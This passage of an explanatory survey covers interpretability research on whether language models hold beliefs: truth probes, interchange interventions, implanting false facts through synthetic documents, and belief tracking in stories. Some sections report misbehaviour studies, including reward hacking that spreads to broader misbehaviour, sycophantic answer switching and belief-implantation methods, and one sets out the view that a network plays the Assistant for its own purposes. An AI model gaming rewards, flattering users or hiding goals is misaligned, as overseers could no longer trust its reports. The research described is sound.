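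That calculation shortens the remaining direction, but Makelov and colleagues define a swap for directions of length one. Restoring the length makes the output 5 again. The diagonal between h₁ and h₂ also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the output unit responds to only one direction and both cases reduce to it. The three-unit network therefore can't show that the test distinguishes a real variable from an illusory one. Both sides also accept that a different choice of coordinates for the hidden units would make the diagonal the direction that carries x. Makelov and colleagues think this matters less in real models, where such a change of coordinates would have to mix separate components.

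The two groups also disagree about what counts as success. In the feed-forward block, the swap changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues count as finding nothing. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the measured preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so a component that consistently supplies half the shift is important.

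In a further experiment on GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction came from a single pair of facts and may only return the source's answer. The disagreement had narrowed by the time the conference version appeared (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). Geiger, who co-wrote Wu and colleagues' reply, also co-wrote that version.

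Parasite features can occur without ignored dimensions. Suppose the model with the gender neuron also used g to choose between "he" and "she" later in the sentence. The model would then use both g and n, so removing ignored directions would leave the false link in place. The swapped activations can also look normal. If g is −1 or +1 and the coordinates are g and n − g/2, swapping g from the woman into the man gives g = 1 and n = 0.5, which are the activations of a feminine plural subject such as "The women next to the counter".

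The link between gender and the verb's number is false because gender does not determine the verb's number in ordinary runs. Sutter and colleagues concede that it is hard to define exactly when two directions in a network are unrelated. We know from English grammar that gender and number are unrelated, but a carry does affect a sum, so their argument about addition depends on the further checks.

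### When a block of activations keeps its meaning

Independently trained networks can store the same information in different coordinates. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start with a network description whose coordinates are already divided into blocks, one for each variable of the coarse description. They prove that a change of coordinates preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks if and only if it rearranges information within each block and then, at most, reorders the coordinates.

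Their example of a harmful change of coordinates has two binary variables, x₁ and x₂, each in its own block. The new coordinates are y₁, which is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ, and y₂, which equals x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁ rather than fixing a variable at a chosen value, and recovering x₁ takes both new coordinates.

Replacing the coordinates g and n with g and n − g/2 fails in the same way. If gender and number are the correct blocks, setting g while keeping n fixed also changes n − g/2, by an amount that depends on the old g. Mixing blocks can still preserve a particular abstraction. For example, suppose a variable records whether two bits in one block differ. Flipping both bits whenever a given bit in another block is 1 mixes the blocks but leaves that variable unchanged.

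Zaghw and colleagues also tested whether an intervention could be transferred from one network to another. They trained eleven autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, on the same artificial data, and used one as the reference. Four of the other ten reconstructed the data accurately enough to use. When the researchers translated edits to whole blocks in the reference network into each of these four, the edits produced nearly the intended changes, with normalised errors of at most 0.012. The setting was favourable because the networks' design matched the process that generated the data.

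The theorem gives researchers a reason to intervene on whole blocks when the coordinates inside them are arbitrary. The blocks and the abstraction are assumed in the theorem, so it doesn't help researchers find the right blocks. Someone who wrongly started from g and n − g/2 would get the same guarantee for those.

### Evidence from a linear swap

Success with a linear map shows that a network's activations distinguish the relevant inputs and that later layers can turn shifts in them into the predicted outputs. How much this rules out depends on the task. In the gender example, a push in one direction always favours the same verb. In the equality task, the same change to one verdict must switch the answer from "yes" to "no" or from "no" to "yes", depending on the other verdict, so an unused link that only pushes towards one answer would fail.

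A successful swap doesn't show that the network sets the swapped value the way the algorithm describes when nobody intervenes. Researchers have to look for that link in ordinary runs, as Makelov and colleagues did for the direction they found in GPT-2's residual stream. The components already known to compute the name's position write to that direction, and it closely matches the direction that most affects the components that select the name.

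## Whether models believe the facts they state

A language model that completes "Paris is in" with "France" behaves as if it believed that Paris is in France. This description also fits its internal computations only if some internal state tracks what is true and the model's output depends on that state.

The usual ways of finding out what someone believes don't work on a language model. When a person chooses between a bet that pays a dollar if P is true and one that pays a dollar if Q is true, her choice shows which she thinks is more likely. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that a model can't collect the dollar and may not care about money. But researchers can read and alter all of its activations, so the paper proposes looking for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false and uses the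 tag to compute the output.

Language models could have beliefs, and whether they do is a question for experiment. Some critics reject the possibility without testing it, because a language model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. For example, evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about some things.

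### Training a probe for truth

The standard experiment begins with statements whose truth is already known. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." They run each one through the model and record one layer's activations at the final full stop, where the model can draw on the whole sentence. They then subtract the average over all the training statements. If h is the resulting list of numbers, the probe multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

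$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the weights w until true statements score close to 1 and false ones close to 0. The trained w is the truth direction for that layer. In a layer with only two activations and w = (2, −1), a statement with activations (1, 0.5) gives z = 1.5 and a probability of 0.82, while a statement with activations (−1, −0.5) gives a probability of 0.18.

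Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, and the city probe trains on only 1,116 statements. A probe with that many weights could fit almost any labelling of its training statements, even a random one, so only its score on held-out statements shows whether it can tell true from false. Poulis and colleagues report this score as AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A probe that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

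In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks on labelled statements to tell true from false using a language model's internal activations, and reached high accuracy. Burns and colleagues had already avoided the need for labels by searching for a readout that gave consistent answers. Consistency can be checked without knowing the right answer. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a consistent readout can't classify it as both. Marks and Tegmark then reported that linear directions in the activations separated true statements from false ones and also worked on new topics.

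### The trouble with "not"

Azaria and Mitchell's data included no negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added some, the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The readout of Burns and colleagues was also fragile.

Later work by Poulis and colleagues suggests a reason for this failure. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain city statements is nearly perfect on other plain statements, but its AUROC on negated ones is close to 0. A probe for something unrelated to truth would score 0.5. A score near 0 means the probe detects something that correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. It may be detecting whether the city and country are associated.

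| Statement | City and country belong together | True |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | yes | no |
| Paris is not in Australia | no | yes |

By the middle layers, the same training data yields a probe that works on statements both with and without negation. Poulis and colleagues also compared a direction that reverses under negation with one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounts for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the other for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounts for about 33%, and in later layers the non-reversing direction accounts for more. Perhaps the model first looks up whether the city and country go together and applies the "not" later, but these measurements only read activations, so they can't establish the order of a computation.

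*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which tested Llama models from 7 billion to 70 billion weights, had already suggested that the failure was due more to the models than to the probes. According to Poulis and colleagues, its probes transferred well across simple logical changes and less well to general-knowledge questions. However, the negation test was easy to pass, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success.

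### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a representation belief-like, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy**: the readout is mostly right about matters the model should know.
- **Coherence**: it gives consistent answers across rephrasings and across logical combinations such as "not" and "and".
- **Uniformity**: the same readout works for different subjects.
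- **Use**: the model draws on the representation, in the way one would draw on a belief, when it computes its output.

The city probe easily meets the accuracy standard, with an almost perfect AUROC on held-out statements. But testing accuracy requires undisputed facts, and for those, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most Westerners. A probe for any of these properties would score just as well. Researchers can't separate them from truth by adding statements about free will or the economy in 2050, because they have no agreed answers to score the probe against.

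In tests of coherence, the city probe fails in the early layers and does much better in the middle ones, where it also handles two facts joined by "and". It does poorly on statements that require counting, such as Poulis and colleagues' statement that exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany. A probe trained on statements about two cities scores only 0.57 on five-city statements, barely better than chance, while a probe trained on five-city statements scores 0.82. The activations therefore contain some information about whether the count is right, but it lies along a different direction. This is weaker evidence against beliefs about the individual cities, since a person can also know where all five are without having counted.

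Putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement also changes the direction a probe finds. For simple facts, the directions found with and without the question are almost at right angles, and at some layers a probe trained without the question does much worse when it is present. It isn't clear that this counts as incoherence, because the question changes the model's task even though it adds no information about Paris.

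The most informative experiments on uniformity are in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected five kinds of statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and claims about ethical conduct. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The researchers also asked the model science questions, asked them again with a note from a supposed expert who favoured a different answer, and selected the cases in which the model switched to agree. The probes could hardly distinguish these sycophantic answers from answers the model had kept, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

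Transfer to the sycophantic answers was better but still weak in the base models, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants. It was 0.74 for both the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter Llama base models, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 respectively for their chat versions.

A probe trained on all the data at once did well on everything, including the sycophantic answers, so a failure to transfer doesn't prove that no common direction exists. But joint training can also succeed when the model has no single truth variable. Suppose a model represents the truth of statements about cities in unit u and the truth of sums in unit v, and each unit stays at zero when not in use. A probe along u + v would classify both correctly, although the model has two truth variables and never adds them. Ying and colleagues raise the possibility that their general direction is a combination of this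 kind.

They also found that the ordinary angle between two probes predicts transfer poorly. It explained 56% of the variation in the probes' scores, compared with 98% for a measure that gives little weight to dimensions in which the activations barely vary. The right angles between probes with and without the question are therefore weak evidence by themselves that the two directions differ, and the drop in performance is better evidence.

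### Steering along a truth direction

To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein describe how Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false. Marks and Tegmark then changed the activations that supposedly marked the statement as true to mark it as false, and checked whether the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" changed. If such changes reliably make the model worse at the task, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

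A belief should also affect a model's answers to questions that aren't about what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes it recommend a newspaper instead, the representation works more like a belief. They say such tests are hard to design in general, because nobody has a good overall account of how a language model computes its output. A more accurate belief would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but would change their answers in different ways.

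Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B while it answered 1,024 factual questions. For each question they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a fixed multiple of a truth direction to the activations at layer 15 and measured the change in

$$\log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{wrong})$$

Directions specific to one kind of data raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduces the odds by about 7%, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered it further. These effects are small, and Ying and colleagues say they shift the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers.

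In this experiment, the direction that best meets the standard of uniformity does badly on use. Ying and colleagues suggest that it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, or that it is only a sum of narrower directions and the model uses the narrower ones. The result is also hard to interpret because steering shifts the model's activations by the same amount in the same direction for every question, whereas an interchange intervention takes its value from a particular source input. If everything a model processes were marked as slightly truer, it isn't obvious that its answers should improve.

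### Stability when the prompt is full of inventions

People's beliefs also tend to last. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must do so, but suggest that it may be reasonable to demand some stability within a single conversation. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, asked 21 open models whether true statements were true, false or neither. They then asked again with 100 other statements placed before the question, and counted how many of the true statements each model no longer called true.

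The typical model withdrew just over half of its correct answers about where cities are when the added statements were about invented places, such as the city of Norminsk in the country of Jamoates. It withdrew 27% when they were about places from well-known fiction, such as Bikini Bottom. For definitions of words, the figures were 49% or 67% for invented words, depending on how the researchers made them up, and 34% for words from fiction. An answer of "neither" also counted as a withdrawal, so some of these models may have become more cautious without treating the facts as false.

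Dies and colleagues also report a version with probes, in which the rates stay below 8%. In this version the model processes each statement separately, so the invented statements never appear as context for the real facts. The researchers relabel the invented statements as true, train a new probe on the activations, and check which real facts it now rejects. This measures how far the probe's boundary moves when the labels change, so the low rates don't show that models keep their beliefs and only change what they say. Testing whether the model's own representation is stable would require applying the original probe to real facts that follow the invented statements in the same prompt.

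### Training false facts into a model

Truth directions concern how a model handles a sentence it is given. A belief also affects inferences and actions when nobody has stated it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) note that nearly every theory explains beliefs by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models have the representations, but consider the evidence for the dispositions inconclusive.

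Researchers can get at inference and action by giving a model a new belief and watching what changes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama-3.3-70B believe 24 false facts, one at a time. One was that cakes bake best at 450°F, where the normal temperature is 350°F. For each fact they wrote a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which it was true. They compared three ways of getting the fact into the model:

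- **Prompting.** Another language model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the most effective.
- **Mechanistic editing.** They broke the description into single claims and used a method called AlphaEdit to overwrite each one in the weights, for example changing 350 to 450.
- **Synthetic document finetuning.** Language models wrote 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the fact for granted. The researchers then trained the model on these, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

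### Measuring how deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training. They measured it in three ways.

The researchers first tested generality by asking the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. A second language model judged whether each response fitted 450°F or 350°F, and the researchers left out responses that did not clearly fit either. Prompting and document training both did well, while mechanistic editing did poorly.

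The second was robustness. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the error in a text that contained the implanted fact. They had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Models often abandoned beliefs that came from prompting but kept most of those that came from training on documents, and some even tried to persuade the opposing model. In a separate test on six facts with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, longer reasoning made little difference. When asked about cakes, it cited 350°F as the common advice but still chose 450°F.

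The third test examined internal representation. Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the real version as false. Prompted facts therefore passed this test, even though the model gave them up under pressure. The probe may partly reflect what is assumed in the current conversation, which would make it a poor measure of lasting belief.

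In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any single direction that could expose the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and also used 20 facts they hadn't implanted. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on that one. Including implanted truths makes it harder for the probe to succeed merely by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents.

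How well document training worked depended on how plausible the fact was to begin with.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join BRICS in January 2025 | mostly kept | missed all of them |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | mostly kept | missed three of five |
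| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | mostly kept | detected |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | some given up | detected |

The gravity case is the clearest example of a shallow belief. The trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It is hard to say what such a model believes about gravity, because a list of its beliefs would have to include the law for some purposes and exclude it for others.

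Slocum and colleagues warn that a model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a fact that the stricter probe detects. They found that one of these probes responded partly to how normal a statement seemed, and that the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The probe may therefore have been detecting a trace of the training material.

The tests of generality are also hard to interpret because the universe contexts spell out some of the implications of each fact, and the documents follow them. A model that gives the right consequences may have learned several of them directly instead of inferring them from one changed belief. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) guards against a similar problem by using documents that describe what the authorities reward but leave out any AI system acting on that knowledge, since a model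 could imitate the behaviour. If training on these documents shifts the model's behaviour towards what they describe as rewarded, the model has presumably combined the new belief with something like a goal.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

Document training needs a new model for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They used Qwen3-8B and a bank of roughly 10,000 false facts, with a few hundred documents for each. During training, each document followed a tag containing its fact. They then tested the model on facts not used in training.

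On simple questions, the rate at which the model "believed" these new facts rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. But the measure counts a response as a failure if it mentions the prompt as the source, and the original model often accepted the tagged fact while almost always citing the prompt. Much of the increase therefore reflects the model no longer citing its source, which it could learn to do without believing the fact. Sutradhar and Roger raise the same concern about a further round of training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag, which raised the scores but made them harder to trust as a measure of belief.

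Two other results help to separate these possibilities. When a user asked the model whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, it gave up the tagged facts more readily than models trained on documents about one fact, which suggests a shallower belief. The researchers also used a tool that translates activations in the middle layers into the words they point towards, and counted words such as "false" and "incorrect". These words appeared strongly in the original model when the tagged fact was false, but hardly appeared in the trained model, just as they hardly appear for real facts.

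The second result is encouraging, but the tag seems to matter more than it would if the model believed the statements. When Sutradhar and Roger put the same false statements in the prompt without the tag, the trained model's count was lower than the original model's but no longer close to zero. The trained model may have learned not to question whatever the tag contains. The absence of words like "false" is also weaker evidence of belief than a representation of the fact as true would be.

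Sutradhar and Roger also found that models trained on documents about a single fact lost much of their more general ability to tell real entities from invented ones. The model with the tag mostly kept this ability.

### Beliefs that don't carry over to later training

If a model really held a belief, one might expect the belief to influence what it learned next. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested this using reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a trick, such as ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn such tricks can start behaving badly in unrelated situations, but earlier work found that the bad behaviour mostly doesn't spread if the training prompt says the tricks are acceptable.

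The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. On tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, the model appeared to hold the implanted view deeply. It expressed the view when asked directly, applied it in related tasks and kept to it in debate. It also approved of its own reward hacks.

Jose and Stastny then trained the model on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that it learned to cheat. If it had taken in the view that cheating was acceptable, the misbehaviour should not have spread, but it spread more than usual. On a misbehaviour scale from 0 to 1, four runs with the implanted view scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs without it scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable did prevent the spread.

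Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override the model's existing link between cheating and bad conduct. When they instead used documents to create a new link, between reward hacking and particular ethical stances, models that later learned to cheat did adopt those stances. The contrast resembles the one between implanting a false law of gravity and implanting an obscure event. But approval of reward hacking is a value judgement, and Slocum and colleagues designed their tests for facts, so the result may not apply to factual beliefs, such as the temperature for baking cakes. The result does show that a model can pass tests of generality and robustness and later learn in a way that goes against the belief it seemed to hold.

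### One truth variable or a network of beliefs

None of these experiments uses interchange interventions to test a whole network of beliefs, inferences and actions. Marks and Tegmark changed the model's representation of whether one statement was true, and Ying and colleagues pushed activations along one direction at a time. The implanting experiments examine inferences and actions, but they change the model's weights or prompt and observe the outcome, rather than locating a state that carries the belief and swapping it.

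For the cake example, a coarse description with some structure might have three variables: the usual baking temperature, how quickly ovens wear out, and the temperature to write into a recipe. The first determines the other two. Swapping the baking temperature should change both the recipe and the estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, whereas swapping only the rate of wear should change the estimate but not the recipe.

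A source input for the first swap is hard to find. Another run can supply a replacement value for a running sum because the sum varies between inputs, but a settled belief about baking has the same value on every input. Truth directions avoid this problem because they concern the sentence in the prompt, whose truth can vary between inputs. For the same reason, the umbrella example is hard to carry out, since the sentence about umbrellas keeping people dry never appears in the prompt and there is no obvious place to edit it.

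Sutradhar and Roger's model offers a possible way round this, although they didn't use it for this purpose. Its weights stay fixed while the fact in the tag varies, so activations from a run with 450°F in the tag could be swapped into a run with 350°F. The swap would have to be made after the tag, because replacing the activations at the tag itself would be little more than editing the prompt. If one swap changed the recipe and a different one was needed to change the maintenance budget, the model would have two separate records of the baking temperature, and "it believes that cakes bake at 450°F" would describe its behaviour better than its internal computations.

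## Whose beliefs are found: the model's, a story character's or the assistant's

A fictional character's beliefs, unlike a settled belief about baking, vary from one story to the next, so researchers can test them with ordinary interchange interventions. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this and proposed an algorithm that runs from the first mention of a character to the model's answer.

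### Two people in a restaurant

In one story, Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer, and then Carla grabs an opaque cup and fills it with coffee. Under the prompt's rules, a character forms a belief only by doing something or seeing it done. The model is then asked what Bob or Carla believes a container holds, and the right answer is "unknown" if that character has no belief about it. Some versions of the story also specify whether each character can see what the other does.

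The main model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, answered 95% of the questions correctly without these visibility sentences and 92% with them. Many smaller models did much worse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 72% without the sentences and 31% with them.

The proposed algorithm relies on what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a reference. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier word beside some information worth keeping, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later word. When the pointer matches the address, the model copies the payload forward. It does this through attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between tokens. How much a later token t takes from an earlier token s depends on

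$$\exp\left(\frac{(W_Q\, r_t)\cdot(W_K\, r_s)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where r_t and r_s are the two tokens' activations, W_Q and W_K are trained weights, and d is the length of the lists being multiplied. The pointer and the address don't have to be identical, as long as these weights turn them into lists with a large product.

The references record only order of appearance, such as "first character" or "second object". If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the algorithm has five steps.

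1. Number everything in order. Bob, the bottle and beer are each number 1 of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each number 2.
2. At the word "beer", store the address (character 1, object 1) with the payload "drink 1". At "coffee", store (character 2, object 2) with "drink 2".
3. Look up the numbers of Carla and the cup to form the pointer (character 2, object 2).
4. Match the pointer to the address at "coffee" and retrieve "drink 2".
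5. Use "drink 2" as a new pointer, find the word with that number, and retrieve "coffee".

If the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the pointer is (character 1, object 2), which matches neither address. The published pseudocode has no rule for this case, but the models correctly answer "unknown".

### Swapping the number of the drink

In the source story, Carla first fills the cup with tea and Bob then fills the bottle with water, which reverses the order and changes the drinks. The answer to the same question is now "tea", which is drink 1. If we copy the drink's number from this run into the original run after step 4, step 5 retrieves drink 1 of the original story, which is "beer". Neither story gives that answer by itself. A pointer made from the names "Carla" and "cup" would have left the answer at "coffee", so the swap also tests whether the model refers to things by their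 order.

Llama consistently switched to "beer" when the researchers swapped the activations at the last token in any of layers 34 to 52. After layer 56, the same swap produced "tea" in all 80 test cases. So the model apparently first holds the drink's number, then converts it into a word between layers 52 and 56. Swapping all the last token's activations this late would transfer almost any answer, but both results also held when the researchers swapped only a learned subset of directions.

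They tested the other steps in the same way, with 80 pairs of stories for each swap, and plotted interchange-intervention accuracy at each layer. The first four rows of the table use the example above. In the last three, the model starts from "unknown" because the queried character has not seen the other's action.

| What the swap replaces | Predicted answer | Layers where the model matched best |
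|---|---|---|
| Number of the drink, at the last token | beer | 34–52 |
| The drink itself, at the last token | tea | after 56 |
| Addresses and payloads, at both drink words | beer | 33–38 |
| Numbers of the characters and objects, with the drink words frozen | beer | 20–34 |
| Visibility sentence | the drink | 10–23 |
| Question and answer tokens | the drink | after 31 |
| Visibility sentence, question and answer tokens | the drink | after 10 |

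The fourth swap works only if the drink words keep their original activations. Otherwise, the new numbers reach both the pointer and the address, which still match, so the answer should stay the same, and it did.

The last three rows support a third lookback for visibility. Between layers 24 and 31, changing only the visibility sentence or only the later tokens has no effect, but changing both does, as expected if a pointer and an address have to match. It remains unclear what this lookback retrieves. When the researchers blocked attention from the visibility sentence to earlier sentences, the results suggested that it retrieves the observed character's number, but they call this speculation.

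That gap matters because visibility is the part of the algorithm most specific to belief. The first two lookbacks would work equally well for a factual question such as "What did Carla put in the cup?" Also, each container in the stories gets only one drink from one person, so characters may not know what it holds, but they are never mistaken about it.

### Longer and altered stories

Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. On BigToM, an older set of stories that does include false beliefs, the main model seemed to use the same lookbacks in similar layers, but it stored the references along different directions. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because BigToM's stories don't allow all the swaps. With three characters and three objects, all three models could still answer correctly when no character saw another, but none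 did so consistently when characters could see each other.

Referring to things by their order also works less well in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of who loves which food, with no beliefs involved. Suppose the base list says that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source list, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about her. Swapping the last token's activations could then have three effects:

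- "jam", if the model carries over the position, since Joe's jam is second in the base list
- "ale", if it carries over the name Ann
- "pie", if it carries over a pointer to the word "pie" itself

With twenty people in the list, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. A causal model that combined all three methods agreed with the network's predictions 95% of the time. If belief stories work the same way, the five-step algorithm describes what models do in short stories but would need additions for stories with many characters.

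Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied mistaken characters directly. In one example, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is really red. They varied the order of the clauses and always included two colours, so a model could not pass by repeating the last colour or the only one. Such shortcuts are one explanation for why models failed when Ullman altered the usual false-belief stories.

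Distributed alignment search on models with 7 and 14 billion weights found directions that controlled the colour a model gave for Anna's belief. The same directions controlled the colour it gave for reality 87–95% as strongly. They hold a colour without marking whose it is, so "Anna's belief" would be the wrong label for them. Probing would have made that mistake more likely, because in one of the models a probe on the colour words perfectly distinguished those in the belief clause from those in the reality clause.

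The distinction between belief and reality depends on other directions, at the end of the question, which Steele and colleagues call a router. They tested it with a swap much like the one that produced "beer". The model normally completes a sentence such as "The cup is" with the real colour, red. They swapped in activations from a sentence about someone's belief that a different object was, say, green. The answer should become green if these activations carried a colour, but blue, the colour Anna believes the cup to be, if they selected a point of view. It became blue in every case.

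The model also relies on these directions in ordinary runs, whereas a test found no such reliance on the apparent carry variable in Llama. Deleting the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced correct answers about Anna's belief from 96% to zero, and deleting the separate reality router reduced correct answers about reality from 100% to 2%. Deleting random directions made almost no difference. However, the experiments used only a few sentence templates, and a secondary control failed on the Qwen models. Steele and colleagues attribute that failure to slightly unusual source contexts.

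They also had models infer a belief from what a character saw. Changing which of two painters the character watched changed the answer about 99% of the time. This shows that the answer depends on what the character saw, but they changed the text rather than the activations, so we still don't know where in the network this inference happens.

*Mechanist* (2026), which presents findings by an AI system built to discover mechanisms, reports two separable groups of attention heads for reasoning about beliefs in the Pythia models. Adjusting these heads raised scores by 15.3% in a model with 410 million weights, 8.8% in one with a billion and 3.5% in one with 2.8 billion. A hint in the prompt raised them less. These gains show that the heads affect the answers but reveal little about the algorithm.

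### Represented and held beliefs

A reader of *Romeo and Juliet* knows that Romeo believes Juliet is dead but doesn't share the belief. Similarly, a network can represent that Anna believes the cup holds tea without believing so itself. The lookback experiments support the description "this network works out what the characters believe", which could be true of a network that has no beliefs of its own.

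The network would need much more to realise Bob's psychology. Some of its states would have to do what Bob's beliefs do, such as combining with his desires to produce his actions. The lookback algorithm has no variables for desires or actions, and Steele and colleagues say that their stories don't test whether a model predicts what someone will do. Prakash and colleagues also warn against reading their results as evidence of sentience.

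Like Anna's belief, the "reality" in these experiments is part of the story, not the model's own view of the world. The cup and its colour exist only in the story. The swaps therefore distinguish the model's record of what is true in the story from its record of what Anna believes. To separate both from a belief of the model's own, researchers could use a story in which Anna thinks that Paris is in Australia. Swapping Anna's belief should change the model's answers about Anna, but not its answers about Paris or about which currency a visitor should bring.

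The line between describing a character's psychology and realising it is less clear for a very thorough simulation. Suppose a network tracked everything Bob believed and wanted, and used Doyle's rule about desires and methods to work out his actions. Some part of the network would have states that matched Bob's and changed as his did. By Doyle's definition, that part would realise Bob's psychology, even though it can also be seen as only describing him. This hardly matters for Bob in the restaurant story, because all he does there is fill a bottle.

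### The assistant as a character

The distinction between the model's beliefs and a character's matters more for a chatbot's assistant. Developers first train a network to continue all kinds of text, then train it further to write the part of a helpful assistant. In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) propose thinking of such a system as playing a role, so that we can use ordinary words such as "believes" and "wants" for the character without attributing to the network human characteristics it lacks. They apply this to apparent deception and apparent self-awareness.

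The preprint *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares the network to an improvising performer rather than an actor who has studied a part. At each point in a conversation, many characters fit what has been said so far, and the network maintains a distribution over them that narrows as the conversation continues. On this view, there may be no single psychology to map the network to early on, because several characters with different beliefs could still be speaking.

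The AI company Anthropic holds that users mainly interact with one character, the Assistant, and that its traits largely explain how the system behaves. It also describes two opposing views of the network behind that character. In the first, the network is an agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. In the second, the network is more like a simulation engine, and the Assistant is like a person inside the simulation. If the first view is right, an accurate mapping of the network onto the Assistant's psychology would leave out the beliefs and goals that matter most.

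*Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three positions on what it means for a model to take on a persona. Realists say the model has the persona's mental states, simulationists say it simulates the persona, and fictionalists say it generates a fictional character. The paper defends fictionalism about the Assistant and objects that realists can't explain how training would produce the mental states. It is fair to ask for that explanation, but detecting the states wouldn't require it, just as researchers could find the two verdicts in the equality network without knowing how training had put them there.

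Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we can understand the models we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix leaves open whether these are real beliefs and desires. A system has a quasi-belief, roughly, if its behaviour supports attributing that belief to it. On this account, the assistant can have quasi-beliefs even if its mind is only simulated. The account doesn't settle whether the network's internal computations match these quasi-beliefs, because in principle a vast lookup table with the same behaviour would have them too.

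Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this approach focuses on the mechanics of the interaction and leaves out experience. That omission is serious when asking whether the assistant is conscious, but less so when asking which internal states guide its answers.

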